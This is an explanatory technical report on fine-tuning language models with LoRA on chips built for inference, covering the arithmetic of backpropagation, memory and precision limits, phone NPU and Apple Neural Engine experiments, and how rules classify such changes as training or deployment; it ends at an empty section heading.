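# Fine-tuning deployed AI models on chips built for inference

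## What fine-tuning needs that running a model does not

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. For example, a company may want a model that writes in the company's style, or a phone owner may want one that drafts replies the way she would. Graphics processors (GPUs), which are general-purpose chips widely used for AI, can do both jobs. Manufacturers also sell chips meant only for inference, including the neural processors in phones and the server cards that process users' requests. Some less common designs store the weights as electrical conductances or build them into the silicon.

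Chips sold for running AI models may also be able to fine-tune them. Many AI rules are based on the assumption that they cannot, or that the resulting changes are too small to matter. Whether this is true depends on what work fine-tuning requires beyond inference, and how much of that extra work another processor can do.

### Running the model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each one into a row of numbers. The rows then pass through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is one kind of operation, multiplying the rows by a large matrix of weights. If X holds the rows that enter the layer and W is its weight matrix, the layer computes

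Y = XWᵀ

where the raised T means that the matrix has its rows and columns swapped. After some cheaper operations Y becomes the X of the next layer, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. One trip through the stack is a forward pass. To write an answer, the model makes one such pass for each token.

Running a model is easy on a chip in several ways. The weights never change, so the chip only reads them. It can also overwrite a layer's results once the next layer has used them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) noted in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* that this cuts the memory for intermediate results in a network of n layers from an amount proportional to n to a nearly constant one. Language models also need a cache of results for earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. Finally, the sizes of all the matrices are known in advance.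 According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI chips, this lets a compiler plan the whole computation beforehand and pack it tightly into the chip's own memory.

### One training step

Training starts with the same forward pass. The trainer then compares the model's output with the text it should have produced and condenses the difference into one number, the loss. What follows is the backward pass, or backpropagation, which works from the last layer to the first. Each layer receives dY, which records how the loss would respond to small changes in the layer's output, and computes two things from it:

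dX = dY W

dW = dYᵀX

The first, the input gradient, goes to the layer below, which needs it as its own dY. The second, the weight gradient, gives the direction each weight should move. In the last phase, an optimizer adjusts the weights. The common optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW, have to store two running averages between steps for every weight they train.

The formula for dW contains X, the layer's input during the forward pass. A chip that trains must therefore store these inputs, called activations, for every layer until the backward pass uses them, instead of discarding them as it goes. Their size grows with the length of the text. Gradients and optimizer values also take memory. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, count three extra values per trained weight. For a model of 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, that raises the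 total from 6 GB to 24 GB if the extra values have the same precision, not counting activations. The iPhone 17 Pro they used has 12 GB installed, and its operating system kills any app that uses much more than 6 GB.

Fine-tuning also needs more numerical precision than inference. During inference, a small error in a layer's output usually doesn't change the chosen word. During fine-tuning, gradients vary widely in magnitude, and the number formats of inference chips can't represent the largest and smallest values. The 16-bit format FP16, for example, has a maximum of 65,504 and rounds very small values to zero. The weight updates are also small. Geyko and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.00001, and a weight stored in 4 bits has only sixteen possible values, too few to represent such small changes.

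Fine-tuning also requires the chip to rewrite weights in memory. A complete run over one user's 405 records took 1,215 steps, and each step changed every weight being trained. Memory that is slow or hard to rewrite, or that can't be rewritten at all, rules out the plain form of fine-tuning, however fast the chip multiplies.

Fine-tuning also needs software that inference does not. The product dY W reads the weight matrix along its other dimension, and a chip needs a separate small program, called a kernel, to do that quickly. Inference never uses this kernel, so it may not exist. Training also heats the chip for longer. A phone answers a request in seconds and then cools, but the iPhone in these measurements trained for hours. As it heated up, its speed fell from 166 tokens per second and settled between 83 and 89, with most of the slowdown coming within minutes.

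### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes several of these obstacles at once by leaving W alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each weight matrix and training the product of two thin matrices added to it. In the notation of Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, a layer with an adapter computes

Y = XWᵀ + s(XAᵀ)Bᵀ

W has n_out rows and n_in columns, A has r rows and n_in columns, and B has n_out rows and r columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. Hu and colleagues set the constant scale s to α/r, with α fixed at the start. Zheng and colleagues use α = 32 and r = 16, so s is 2. The brackets mean that the chip multiplies by Aᵀ first, which reduces each token's row to r numbers, and then by Bᵀ, which expands it to n_out numbers. The chip therefore never has to build the large matrix BA during training.

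At the start A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. The adapter then adds nothing, and training begins from exactly the original model. The gradients follow from the formula:

dB = s dYᵀ(XAᵀ)

dA = s (dY B)ᵀX

Because B starts at zero, dA is zero in the first step and only B changes. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change.

A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 frozen weights. A rank-16 adapter has 16 × 4,096 numbers in A and as many in B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the layer. Full fine-tuning would store three extra values for each of the layer's weights, about 50 million numbers, while LoRA stores three for each adapter weight, about 393,000.

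For the whole of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank 4 and adapters on only two of the matrices in each layer, the file storing the result of a fine-tuning run shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A user can keep the adapter separate from the base model and swap it for another, or merge it by computing W + sBA once and storing the sum. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model. Merging requires W to be stored in rewritable memory.

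The number of matrices that carry adapters matters more for quality than the adapters' rank. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) could not match full fine-tuning on large models with Hu's usual choice of adapting two matrices per layer, but did match it by adapting all of them. On the iPhone, adapting all the matrices reduced training speed by 17 to 27% at the ranks Geyko and colleagues tried, 8 and 32, because each additional adapter starts its own small computation and its thin matrices do not fill the chip's matrix units.

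### The three products that remain

LoRA does much less for the arithmetic. The input gradient of a layer with an adapter is

dX = dY W + s(dY B)A

and its first term still contains the whole frozen matrix. Nobody wants to change W, but the layers below need dX to train their own adapters, and the only way to get it is to multiply by W. The forward pass uses W as well. A third use comes from checkpointing, the standard remedy for activation memory, which Chen and colleagues brought to deep networks in general. The trainer keeps only some of the activations, throws the rest away, and recomputes them during the backward pass from the nearest one it kept. That costs about one extra forward pass.

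For the example layer the count of multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition) per token comes out as follows.

| Work per token, in millions of multiply-adds | Inference | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward product, XWᵀ | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| The same product again, for checkpointing | none | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Input gradient, dY W | none | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Weight gradient, dYᵀX | none | 16.8 | none |
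| Adapter products, all phases | none | none | 0.5 |
| Total | 16.8 | 67.1 | 50.9 |

LoRA saves a quarter of the work with checkpointing and about a third without it. Measurements on GPUs show similar savings. *FedQuad* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, an older language model, takes 1,002 milliseconds per batch, while LoRA takes 699, or 30% less. Hu and colleagues had found a 25% saving on GPT-3. *Long Exposure* (2025) similarly concludes that methods of this kind do not, in general, reduce computation significantly.

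Geyko and colleagues timed a 250-token training step on the phone at 3.55 seconds and attributed 0.15 seconds of it, about 4%, to the adapter, including the optimizer. The frozen model took the rest. One way to reduce the frozen model's time is to put adapters only on the upper layers, because the backward pass can then stop at the lowest layer that has one. With adapters on the last 18 of the model's 36 blocks (a block is a group of layers that repeats through the model), a 512-token step took 0.60 times as long, though the adapters could learn somewhat less.

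Inference chips are candidates for fine-tuning because of this imbalance. Three large products per layer make up almost all the work, and an inference chip is built to do the first two. The third uses the same weights with the operands exchanged. The adapter and the optimizer need precision and frequent writes, but they are small enough for an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues split the job this way, running the frozen products on a phone's neural processor and everything else on its main processor (CPU).

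LoRA does not reduce the memory activations need, as *CARE-LoRA* (2026) points out, and activations become the main obstacle once the base model's gradients and optimizer values are gone. Without checkpointing, Geyko's 3-billion-weight model peaked at 2.3 GB with 32 tokens and 4.7 GB with 256, and iOS terminated the app at 512. Checkpointing every block allowed training on 1,024 tokens with 4.1 GB, but training ran at 0.77 to 0.85 times the speed wherever both versions fitted in memory.

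The choice of how often to checkpoint has a neat theoretical answer that turned out wrong for this model. If all layers cost the same memory, Chen and colleagues showed, a network of n layers does best with about √n segments, which for 36 blocks means groups of six. Geyko and colleagues fitted their measurements at 1,024 tokens with

M(K) = 8.1 MB × 36/K + 282 MB × K + 3.61 GB

where K is the number of blocks per group. The first term covers the saved results at the boundaries between groups, the second the activations inside the one group under recomputation, and the last everything else, mainly the weights. The inside of a block takes about 35 times as much memory as its boundary, so the minimum lies at K = 1. Extended to a single group of all 36 blocks, which amounts to no checkpointing, the formula gives nearly 14 GB, more than the phone has.

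### Quantized base weights

To fit a model into a phone or a single GPU, engineers quantize it, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. A typical scheme divides the weights into groups, often of 64, and stores a 4-bit code for each weight and a scale for each group. Until 2023 this worked for inference but broke down during training. QLoRA, the method of Dettmers and colleagues, made it work for training too. It keeps the frozen weights in memory at 4 bits and the adapter at 16 bits. To use a frozen matrix, the chip expands it to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the expanded copy. Fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model took over 780 GB with ordinary 16-bit training and under 48 GB with QLoRA, which fits on one professional GPU. For a 7-billion-weight model, the 4-bit base took 5,048 MB and the adapter took 26 MB.

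The resulting adapter is fitted to a compressed model, and the gradients that trained it passed through compressed weights. How much harm this does is not settled. Zheng and colleagues compared the adapter gradients of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, with a 32-bit reference. The relative error was 9.3% with 16-bit frozen weights, 18.8% with the 8-bit format used by the phone's inference software, and 98% with a 4-bit format, which leaves almost nothing usable. Yet Geyko's adapters, trained on a 4-bit base, scored as well on the phone as on a server with the same 4-bit weights, and Dettmers and colleagues found no loss from 4-bit training compared with 16-bit training.

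The model probably explains much of the gap. Most layers of Qwen3.5-4B are recurrent, meaning they carry a state from one token to the next, so an error in a weight affects every later token. When Zheng and colleagues kept the recurrent matrices at 16 bits and the others at 8, the error fell to 9.6%. Their 4-bit format was also cruder than QLoRA's, with one scale for each block of 32 weights and evenly spaced values. Distance from a 32-bit model's gradient is also a severe test for an adapter that will run only on the compressed model.

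Quantization complicates the software more than the arithmetic. The weights in a group are neighbours along the layer's input dimension. A forward product sums along that dimension, so the chip can add up 64 products and apply the shared scale once. The backward product sums along the other dimension, where every weight has a different scale, so it needs a kernel that reads the stored codes in another order. Geyko and colleagues looked for such a kernel in the August 2026 source code of eleven runtimes, the programs that execute models on a device. Six had no backward pass for quantized weights. Three expanded the weights before multiplying, which is slower. ExecuTorch, a runtime for mobile devices, had added a fast kernel in July.

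The eleventh runtime was MLX, Apple's own framework. It contained a fast backward kernel that the program never called and that read and wrote outside its memory for some matrix sizes. After the repair, a complete training run took 1.74 hours instead of 2.55 on the same phone with the same arithmetic. All eleven runtimes had optimized the forward direction. So a chip can be limited to inference by its circuits or only by the software its programmers had reason to write, and the two cases look the same to a buyer.

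### Four kinds of inference chip

Inference-oriented accelerators fall into four groups, and each lacks something different.

Neural processing units (NPUs), the matrix-multiplying processors in phones and laptops, usually lack software for running the backward pass. Zheng and colleagues found that the interface on Qualcomm's phone chips offered only forward products with quantized weights and 16-bit outputs. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) describes Apple's NPU as inference-only at the level of single operations. When Apple's framework fine-tunes a model on the device, the forward pass may run on the NPU, but the backward pass runs on the GPU or the main processor.

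Server inference cards run forward passes compiled in advance for inputs of fixed size. Their compilers generally do not support gradients, and many of the cards also lack the very fast memory and chip-to-chip links that data centres use to train large models. Those hardware limits matter less for training a small adapter than for training a new model.

Analog in-memory arrays store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device and multiply by letting current flow through it. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024) describe reprogramming these devices as slow and energy-intensive, and the stored values as noisy and prone to drift. They therefore program the base weights once and run the adapters on digital processors beside the arrays. They trained the adapters on a GPU that simulated the analog hardware.

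Chips with a model fixed in the silicon have no writable base weights. An adapter cannot be merged into those weights, so it can only be stored in separate memory next to the fixed circuit.

Li's arrangement shows the difference between running an adapter trained elsewhere and training one on the chip itself. Both change the model in use. Running an adapter needs only some spare memory and a way to add a small product to each layer's output. Training one needs gradients or a substitute for them, such as the method MeZO, which estimates the update from forward passes alone.

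### Training or deployment

Laws and policies can treat such a change as training or as deployment. If a rule counts it as training, whoever makes the change takes on duties of a model developer, such as documenting the training data, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting to a regulator. To avoid putting these duties on every small adjustment, legislators often attach them to a compute threshold, an amount of training arithmetic measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a rule counts it as deployment, meaning the use of a model that somebody else made, whoever makes the change has the duties of a user or operator, who must supervise the system, tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and answer for the results in a particular setting. The European Union's AI Act calls these two roles provider and deployer.

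The technical facts fit neither category neatly. A company that trains an adapter on its customer letters leaves the base model unchanged and stores the adapter in a separate file of a few megabytes. If it merges the adapter into the model, every weight in the affected matrices may change, but the model gives the same answers as it did with the separate adapter, apart from rounding. The two cases would therefore differ under a test of whether someone altered the model's weights, but not under a test of whether the model behaves differently.

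Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Each token of training text takes roughly the same compute whatever it contains, about 21.4 billion FLOP for the frozen products of Qwen3.5-4B, so the total mostly reflects the model's size and the amount of text. The same training steps that change a model's tone or vocabulary can also change its safeguards, the trained behaviour that makes it refuse harmful requests, and FLOP counts don't distinguish these runs.

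Location used to help distinguish training from use, because training took place on a developer's GPUs and use took place somewhere else. But Geyko and colleagues trained each user's adapter on the phone that would run it, using that person's history. The user has technically trained a model, even though in the ordinary sense they have only used their phone.

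## LoRA training on phone neural processors

A phone's inference software lacks only one of the three large products in a LoRA training step, the input gradient dY W. Zheng and colleagues added it to the software for the Hexagon, the NPU in Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, which many Android phones use. In an October 2026 preprint, they reported using it to train adapters for models of up to 4 billion weights on two phones with 16 GB of memory each, the OnePlus 13T and the OnePlus 15.

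The Hexagon is used for its speed. On the 13T, its matrix engine reaches 4.65 trillion floating-point operations per second on a forward product, compared with 0.178 trillion on the CPU. The 15's CPU is much better at this work, and the figures for that phone are about 5.3 trillion on the matrix engine and 0.78 trillion on the CPU.

### How the two processors share the work

The training program runs on the CPU in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, and holds everything that changes: the adapters, the optimizer's running averages, and the training graph, which is the record of operations that backpropagation retraces. A second program, which extends the Hexagon code of the open-source inference engine llama.cpp, keeps the frozen weights in memory and only multiplies by them. The training program sends it requests for one matrix at a time, each flagged as forward or backward.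 A forward request sends X and returns XWᵀ, and a backward request sends dY and returns dY W. The CPU then adds the adapter's contribution.

The only information the NPU program needs about Qwen3.5-4B, the main test model, is its 248 frozen matrices. To run the whole training graph on the NPU, Zheng and colleagues would have had to rewrite the graph, the recurrent layers and the optimizer for Qualcomm's compiler. The adapters never reach the NPU, so nothing on the NPU needs rewriting during training.

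### Reading the weights in the other direction

The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of the weight matrix W, so it has to read W along its other dimension. Storing a second, transposed copy of the weights would be the simplest solution, but it would take gigabytes of memory that the phone doesn't have free. With 8-bit weights, the copy would also differ slightly from the original. Each block of 32 weights shares one scale, and the transposed copy would group different weights into each block, so many would round to different values. The backward pass would then compute gradients for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass.

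Zheng and colleagues instead made the matrix engine read the existing weights for both jobs. The engine has one input for activations and another for weights, and it expects a different arrangement of numbers at each. In a forward pass the NPU takes a tile of 32 by 32 weights, expands it from 8 bits to 16, and feeds it to the weight input. For the backward pass they transposed the whole equation:

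dXᵀ = WᵀdYᵀ

Transposing a product reverses its order, so Wᵀ is now on the left, where the activations normally go. The NPU therefore sends the expanded weights to the activation input and the gradients to the weight input, a technique called operand exchange. The exchange is fast because the forward pass already expands each tile into the arrangement that the activation input needs for Wᵀ, so only the gradients need rearranging. In a simulator of the newer NPU, the exchange took 76 cycles per tile, while expanding and rearranging the tile as a weight took 152 to 182.

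The forward and backward passes should now use exactly the same matrix. This can be checked with a dY that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, since dY W is then one row of W. On both phones, the rows returned matched the forward weights bit for bit for the matrix shapes tested.

Some matrices stay at 16 bits, so the NPU doesn't need to expand them. It copies a window of rows into its 8 MB of fast on-chip memory, rearranges and multiplies them there, then repeats this for the next window.

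### Keeping the gradients usable

Weights can still be too inaccurate for training even when the forward and backward passes share them. In Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit weights gave a gradient error of 18.8%. Keeping only the recurrent layers' gates (the small matrices that control how much of the state carries over) at 16 bits still gave an error of 20.2%. The system therefore keeps all five kinds of recurrent matrix at 16 bits and the rest of the weights at 8, which reduced the error to 9.6%.

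Some parts of the model did worse than the average error suggests. Cosine similarity measures whether two gradients point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. With 8-bit weights throughout, the gradient for the worst part of the model had a similarity of 0.47 to the 32-bit gradient, and the mixed policy raised that to 0.96. With 4-bit weights, the worst part scored −0.33, so training would have pushed it partly the wrong way.

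The 9.6% error compares with 7.7% in the same test for bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for training on GPUs. Zheng and colleagues made these comparisons on four examples in a program that emulates the NPU's arithmetic. The policy uses some extra memory. The NPU program holds 4.74 GB of weights for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 7.14 GB if all of them stayed at 16 bits. Models without recurrent layers, such as Llama-3.2-3B, use 8 bits throughout.

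The narrow range of FP16 causes a separate problem. The matrix engine adds up products in 37-bit cells but outputs FP16 numbers, so small gradients can be rounded to zero, and the CPU cannot recover them by using more precision afterwards. GPU training commonly multiplies the loss by one large factor to lift all the gradients into range, but here the gradients of different tokens differ too much in size for one factor to suit them all.

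The CPU multiplies each row of dY, which corresponds to one token, by its own power of two to bring the row's largest value near 4,096. It divides the result by the same factor afterwards. A power of two changes only a number's exponent, so the scaling adds no rounding error. The sums inside the product can still overflow, so the NPU flags any row whose partial result reaches 60,000, just under FP16's maximum, and the CPU resends only that row, 256 times smaller, up to three times. No row needed a retry in the complete Qwen3.5 runs. Training Qwen3-4B, which has no recurrent layers, caused 52 retries in one full pass through the data.

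Testing also showed that the engine can return ordinary-looking numbers when a row contains an invalid value from a failed calculation. This matters little for inference, but in training it could hide a failed gradient. However, the adapter's own calculation on the CPU uses the same row and passes the invalid value on, so the trainer still detects the failure.

### The work left on the CPU

The remaining work limits the speedup from moving the frozen products to a fast processor. In a CPU-only trainer on the OnePlus 13T, after some basic improvements, the frozen products took 55% of the CPU time. Even an infinitely fast NPU would have made that trainer only about 2.2 times faster. The other 45% went to many small operations, conversions between number formats, the adapters and the recurrent layers' own calculations.

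Zheng and colleagues rewrote the recurrent layers, the adapters and the final layer as single operations instead of long chains of small ones. They also computed word probabilities only where the training text has an answer to learn. For one batch of 3,431 tokens, these changes cut the CPU-only time from 361.0 to 251.4 seconds. Moving the multiplications by frozen weights to the NPU then cut it to 62.4 seconds, which is 4.03 times as fast as the improved CPU trainer and 5.79 times as fast as the original. The 4.03 figure is the fairer comparison because the faster CPU code doesn't need an NPU.

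The last speedup comes from running the CPU and NPU in parallel. The CPU requests dY W from the NPU, computes the adapter's gradients while the NPU works, and waits only when it needs to add the two results. This made steps about 8% faster on the 13T and 13% faster on the 15.

After these changes, the NPU no longer limits the speed. In a profile of one example on the OnePlus 15, requests to the NPU, including the time spent waiting for it, took 15% of the CPU time, while the rewritten CPU operations took 56%. Consistent with this, the OnePlus 15 was no faster than the 13T in complete runs, despite its newer NPU.

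### What the runs produced

The main test imitates a phone that learns overnight from the day's data. It continues training the previous night's adapter for Qwen3.5-4B on 882 examples labelled on the phone. Two passes through the examples took 222 optimizer steps and covered 1.48 million tokens, which required about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for matrix products with the frozen weights. Each of the six runs took 7.8 to 9.0 hours of active training (excluding loading, validation and pauses), at 46 to 53 tokens per second.

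All six runs produced exactly the same loss at every step and the same final adapter, across two generations of NPU and different numbers of CPU threads. This reproducibility also means that an interruption doesn't change the result. The trainer saves its state after each optimizer step, and when Zheng and colleagues killed the NPU program mid-run, training restarted from the last saved step and ended with the same adapter.

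The quality baseline was a set of adapters trained on an NVIDIA RTX 5090, a powerful desktop GPU. The public benchmark was LaMP-2, in which a model picks a tag for a film using two earlier examples from the same user. A fresh adapter was trained for each model on 3,820 records, and the scores below are the percentages of 692 other records tagged correctly.

| Model | Phone | Active hours | Before training | Trained on the phone | Trained on the GPU, two runs |
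|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | OnePlus 13T | 3.09 | 31.79 | 58.96 | 58.96 and 57.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | OnePlus 15 | 9.06 | 36.85 | 57.51 | 58.24 and 57.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | OnePlus 13T | 4.99 | 32.23 | 61.13 | 61.27 and 61.13 |

On every model, the adapters trained on the phone score within 1.01 percentage points of those trained on the GPU, and the largest gap favours the phone. The phone's largest shortfall is 0.73 points, or five records. MeZO, the forward-only method, reached at most 37.86% on any of the three models. All scoring took place on the desktop GPU, with the base model at 16 bits. The table shows that the phone trained the adapters properly, but it doesn't measure any accuracy they might lose when they run on the phone's 8-bit weights.

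On the overnight task, the adapter trained on the phone correctly answered 103 of 175 questions from the following day, and one trained on a GPU answered 108. On a separate set of 510 questions, they answered 241 and 243 correctly. The five-question gap on the first set is well within chance (p = 0.23), though a test that small could also miss a real difference of a few points. The training loss is stronger evidence that the phone matches the GPU. The researchers repeated the GPU run with four random seeds and measured how often the phone's loss fell between the highest and lowest of the four. If the phone behaved like another GPU run, this would happen at 60% of steps, because its loss would be equally likely to hold any of the five ranks. The measured share was 65.8%. These results don't show how much a night of training helps the user, because they only compare the phone with a GPU doing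 the same training.

### Heat, energy and memory

Most of these runs used a cooler attached to the phone. Without one, the OnePlus 15 reached what Android classes as severe heat after about 18 minutes of constant load. Zheng and colleagues then had the trainer pause whenever the phone got too warm and resume once it had cooled. Over 3.22 hours, it paused 81 times and trained for 64% of the time, at an average of 27 tokens per second, 53% of the speed with a cooler. The battery stayed below 38.4 °C.

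At 27 tokens per second, the full overnight job would take about 15 hours, too long for one night. But its 882 long examples are a lot for one person to produce in a day. Geyko and colleagues used less than half as many for a user's whole history. A smaller job of 339,380 tokens finished on the OnePlus 15 in 2.64 hours without a cooler, and an update of that size looks like a more realistic use.

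More CPU threads did not always help. With eight threads and a cooler, the OnePlus 15 ran its CPU at a median of 100.4 °C and took 8.57 hours. With six threads, it stayed in Android's coolest thermal state and took 8.09 hours.

Training with the NPU also takes less energy, 0.23 joules per token compared with 0.71 on the CPU alone. The phone draws more power with the NPU, 13.3 to 13.8 watts compared with about 11, but training finishes much sooner. At 0.23 joules per token, the overnight job uses about 94 watt-hours, roughly three times what a large phone battery holds, so the phone has to be on a charger.

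Memory is the tighter limit. The weights in the NPU program take 4.74 GB, and the trainer peaked at another 4.25 to 4.56 GB. At the worst moments, the 16 GB phones had about 1.8 GB available. They also moved as much as 2.95 GB to slower swap space. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, loads on the OnePlus 13T and passes the start-up checks, but its weights alone leave 1.5 GB of memory available, and Zheng and colleagues trained nothing that large.

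### Earlier systems and the phone's GPU

Earlier work on training with a phone's special-purpose processors used small networks. Mandheling, a system from 2022, split training between a phone's CPU and its digital signal processor, the kind of chip from which the Hexagon NPU developed. HexaTrain, an open-source project from 2026, trains small language models on Hexagon NPUs. Zheng and colleagues describe the networks in both as far smaller than models with billions of weights, and appear to be the first to run backpropagation through a model of that size on a phone's NPU.

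The GPU on the same chip can also train LoRA adapters. QVAC Fabric, software from the cryptocurrency company Tether, does this, and Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) explains how. Before this work, llama.cpp could train only on a CPU, and only by changing all the weights. Tether added the missing backward operations through Vulkan, a programming interface that works on graphics chips from many manufacturers. On Qualcomm's Adreno 830, the GPU in the OnePlus 13T, large multiplications kept crashing. The engineers traced the crashes to an undocumented driver limit and split the multiplications into pieces below 128 MiB. By Tether's own timings, one pass through the data with a model of 1.7 billion weights then took 1 hour 40 minutes on the Adreno 830 and 5.5 minutes on an RTX 4090 desktop GPU. The resulting models were close in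 quality to ones trained with PyTorch.

Zheng and colleagues used Fabric to train Llama-3.2-3B on their two phones. It processed 3.9 tokens per second on the 13T and 5.1 on the 15, compared with 72.9 and 65.1 for their own system. All four Fabric runs on the 13T ended when the software lost contact with the GPU, the longest after just over six minutes.

Much of the 13- to 19-fold gap reflects the software. Fabric pads every record to 512 positions, but the comparison counts only those that hold text, 343 on average. Counting every position the GPU processed would reduce the ratio to between 8 and 13. The padding does slow training for users, but better software could avoid it. Fabric was also slower than the improved CPU trainer, which managed about 14 tokens per second on the 13T with a larger model. Geyko and colleagues sustained 83 to 89 tokens per second on an iPhone's GPU, without the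 NPU. The phones, models and number formats all differ, so these figures can't establish which processor is faster, but they show that a phone's GPU can train at the speed Zheng's system reached on an NPU. The argument for using the NPU on Qualcomm phones is that the available GPU software is slow and unstable there.

No other group seems to have repeated the NPU results. The results agreed across two phones and six runs, which makes a simple measurement error unlikely, but both phones came from the same manufacturer and used the same family of chips.

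### What phone makers offer

MediaTek, Qualcomm's main rival in Android phones, was early to advertise training on the chip. At a trade show in early 2024, MediaTek (2024) demonstrated a phone running adapters, which doesn't require training on the phone. That October it announced the Dimensity 9400, which it called the first mobile chipset to offer on-device LoRA training. xpu.pub's *MediaTek Dimensity 9400* (2024) credits the feature to small changes in the NPU's design and to new software. The next chip has it too, according to Electronic Design's *Multiple Big Cores Plus NPU Target Top-of-the-Line Smartphones* (2025). These product claims don't specify how large a model the chips can train, how fast, or which processor does the backward pass. If the NPU does it, MediaTek had solved the missing-kernel problem two years before Zheng's paper.

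Apple has published research code, and two of its researchers, Song and Tang (2025), first set out to reduce memory use in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, because a phone gives background jobs very little memory. Their program keeps the base model, compressed to 4 bits, in the phone's storage along with the checkpointed activations. It loads, expands, uses and discards one layer at a time. On an iPhone 15 Pro Max with 8 GB of memory, it trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights using about 1 GB of memory or less.

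Training is slow. A step on 256 tokens took 18 seconds with a 3-billion-weight model and 28.6 seconds with a 4-billion-weight one, or about 14 and 9 tokens per second. Expanding the weights took a third or more of each forward pass. Zheng's system runs about five times faster, but on newer phones and with about nine times the memory for a 4-billion-weight model. Song and Tang checked on a server, not on the phone, how well the models learned. They recommend the method for short texts such as messages, because time and memory grow with length.

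LG Uplus, a South Korean carrier, said in October 2026 that it had trained a model on a smartphone as accurately as on a server. A paper on the work is due at a workshop in December. The company plans to use its phone research in its services, according to The Korea Times' *LG Uplus advances smartphone AI with breakthrough papers at top global conference* (2026).

Most developers, though, still train a model before putting it on the phone. O'Reilly, a developer, wanted a model that gives advice on golf swings, so he fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 with LoRA and then converted the result for Android. He did this because developers have little control over the knowledge in the models that come with the phone's operating system.

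Qualcomm's plans for its next NPU also focus on running models. *Qualcomm’s NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones* (Lilly, 2026) lists 50% more shared memory than the OnePlus 15's chip and support for models with 30 billion weights that use only about 3 billion for each token. The extra memory may let the NPU handle larger pieces of a matrix at once, but the CPU takes most of the remaining time in Zheng's system, so a faster NPU would shorten a training step only slightly.

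## Apple's Neural Engine and Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100: training enabled by software

Zheng and colleagues could add the missing operation to the Hexagon because open-source code for that NPU already existed. Developers have no such starting point for Apple's Neural Engine, an NPU that Apple has put in every iPhone chip since 2017 and every Mac chip since the M1 of 2020. Apple publishes no instruction set or driver interface for it. Apps reach it through Core ML, Apple's library for running models, which divides the work among the engine, the GPU and the CPU. An app can request the engine, but it can't require it or find out afterwards which processor did the work.

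Core ML's own fine-tuning does not run the backward pass on the Neural Engine. For *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson searched the compiler, which translates models for Apple's chips, and found that every gradient operation in it was assigned to the GPU. In June 2026, Apple's engineers advised developers to move new neural-network projects to the newer Core AI framework and to use MLX, which runs on the GPU, for training on the device, according to Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026). Core AI covers the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine through one interface, as InfoQ (2026) reported, but it is meant for running models.

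### Weights compiled into the program

In early 2026 a developer who publishes as maderix found a way to send programs to the Neural Engine without Core ML, and used it to run a backward pass there. The main obstacle was that Apple's compiler builds the network and its weights into one program, which still holds the old weights after each training step. On a GPU, a program reads its weights from memory, so a trainer can change them between steps.

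*Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes a system for running and training models directly on the Neural Engine. Kumaresan used it to train a language model of 110 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, on a Mac with an M4 Max chip. The model needed 60 programs that contained weights, and recompiling them took about 4.2 seconds per step, compared with 0.9 seconds for the training arithmetic. Apple's compiler also stopped working after about 119 compilations in one process, so the first version of the system restarted itself after every step.

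A weight update changes a program's weights but not its instructions, so the second version of Orion keeps the compiled instructions, replaces the stored weights and reloads the program. This takes 494 milliseconds per step for all 60 programs. A full step fell from 5.1 seconds to 1.35, and the time for 1,000 steps fell from about 85 minutes to 22.4.

In Orion, the engine runs most of the forward pass and computes the input gradients, while the CPU computes the loss, the weight gradients and the optimizer's updates. The CPU does more than in Zheng's system because Orion trains every weight, not just an adapter.

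An earlier project, ANEgpt, had trained a model of the same size on the engine, but whenever it resumed from saved weights, its loss became invalid after the first step. Kumaresan traced this to three faults: the software compiled its programs before loading the saved weights, some numbers exceeded the range of FP16, and some weight files were corrupt. After these were fixed, Orion ran 1,000 steps without an invalid value.

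The model learned very little in those steps. Its loss started at 12.3 and ended at 8.9 or 9.6 (Kumaresan gives both figures). A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, so after 1,000 steps the model was only slightly better than uniform guessing. The slow first version reached 6.2 in the same number of steps. Kumaresan attributes the difference to the order in which the two versions read the data, but a fault in the weight updates could have the same effect, and only a run with matched data would show which explanation is right. A separate stability test started from pretrained weights, yet its loss at the first step was about 14, which is worse than uniform guessing and far too high for a trained model. Kumaresan claims only that the training loop is mechanically stable and says a useful model would need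 thousands of steps.

### Weights as inputs

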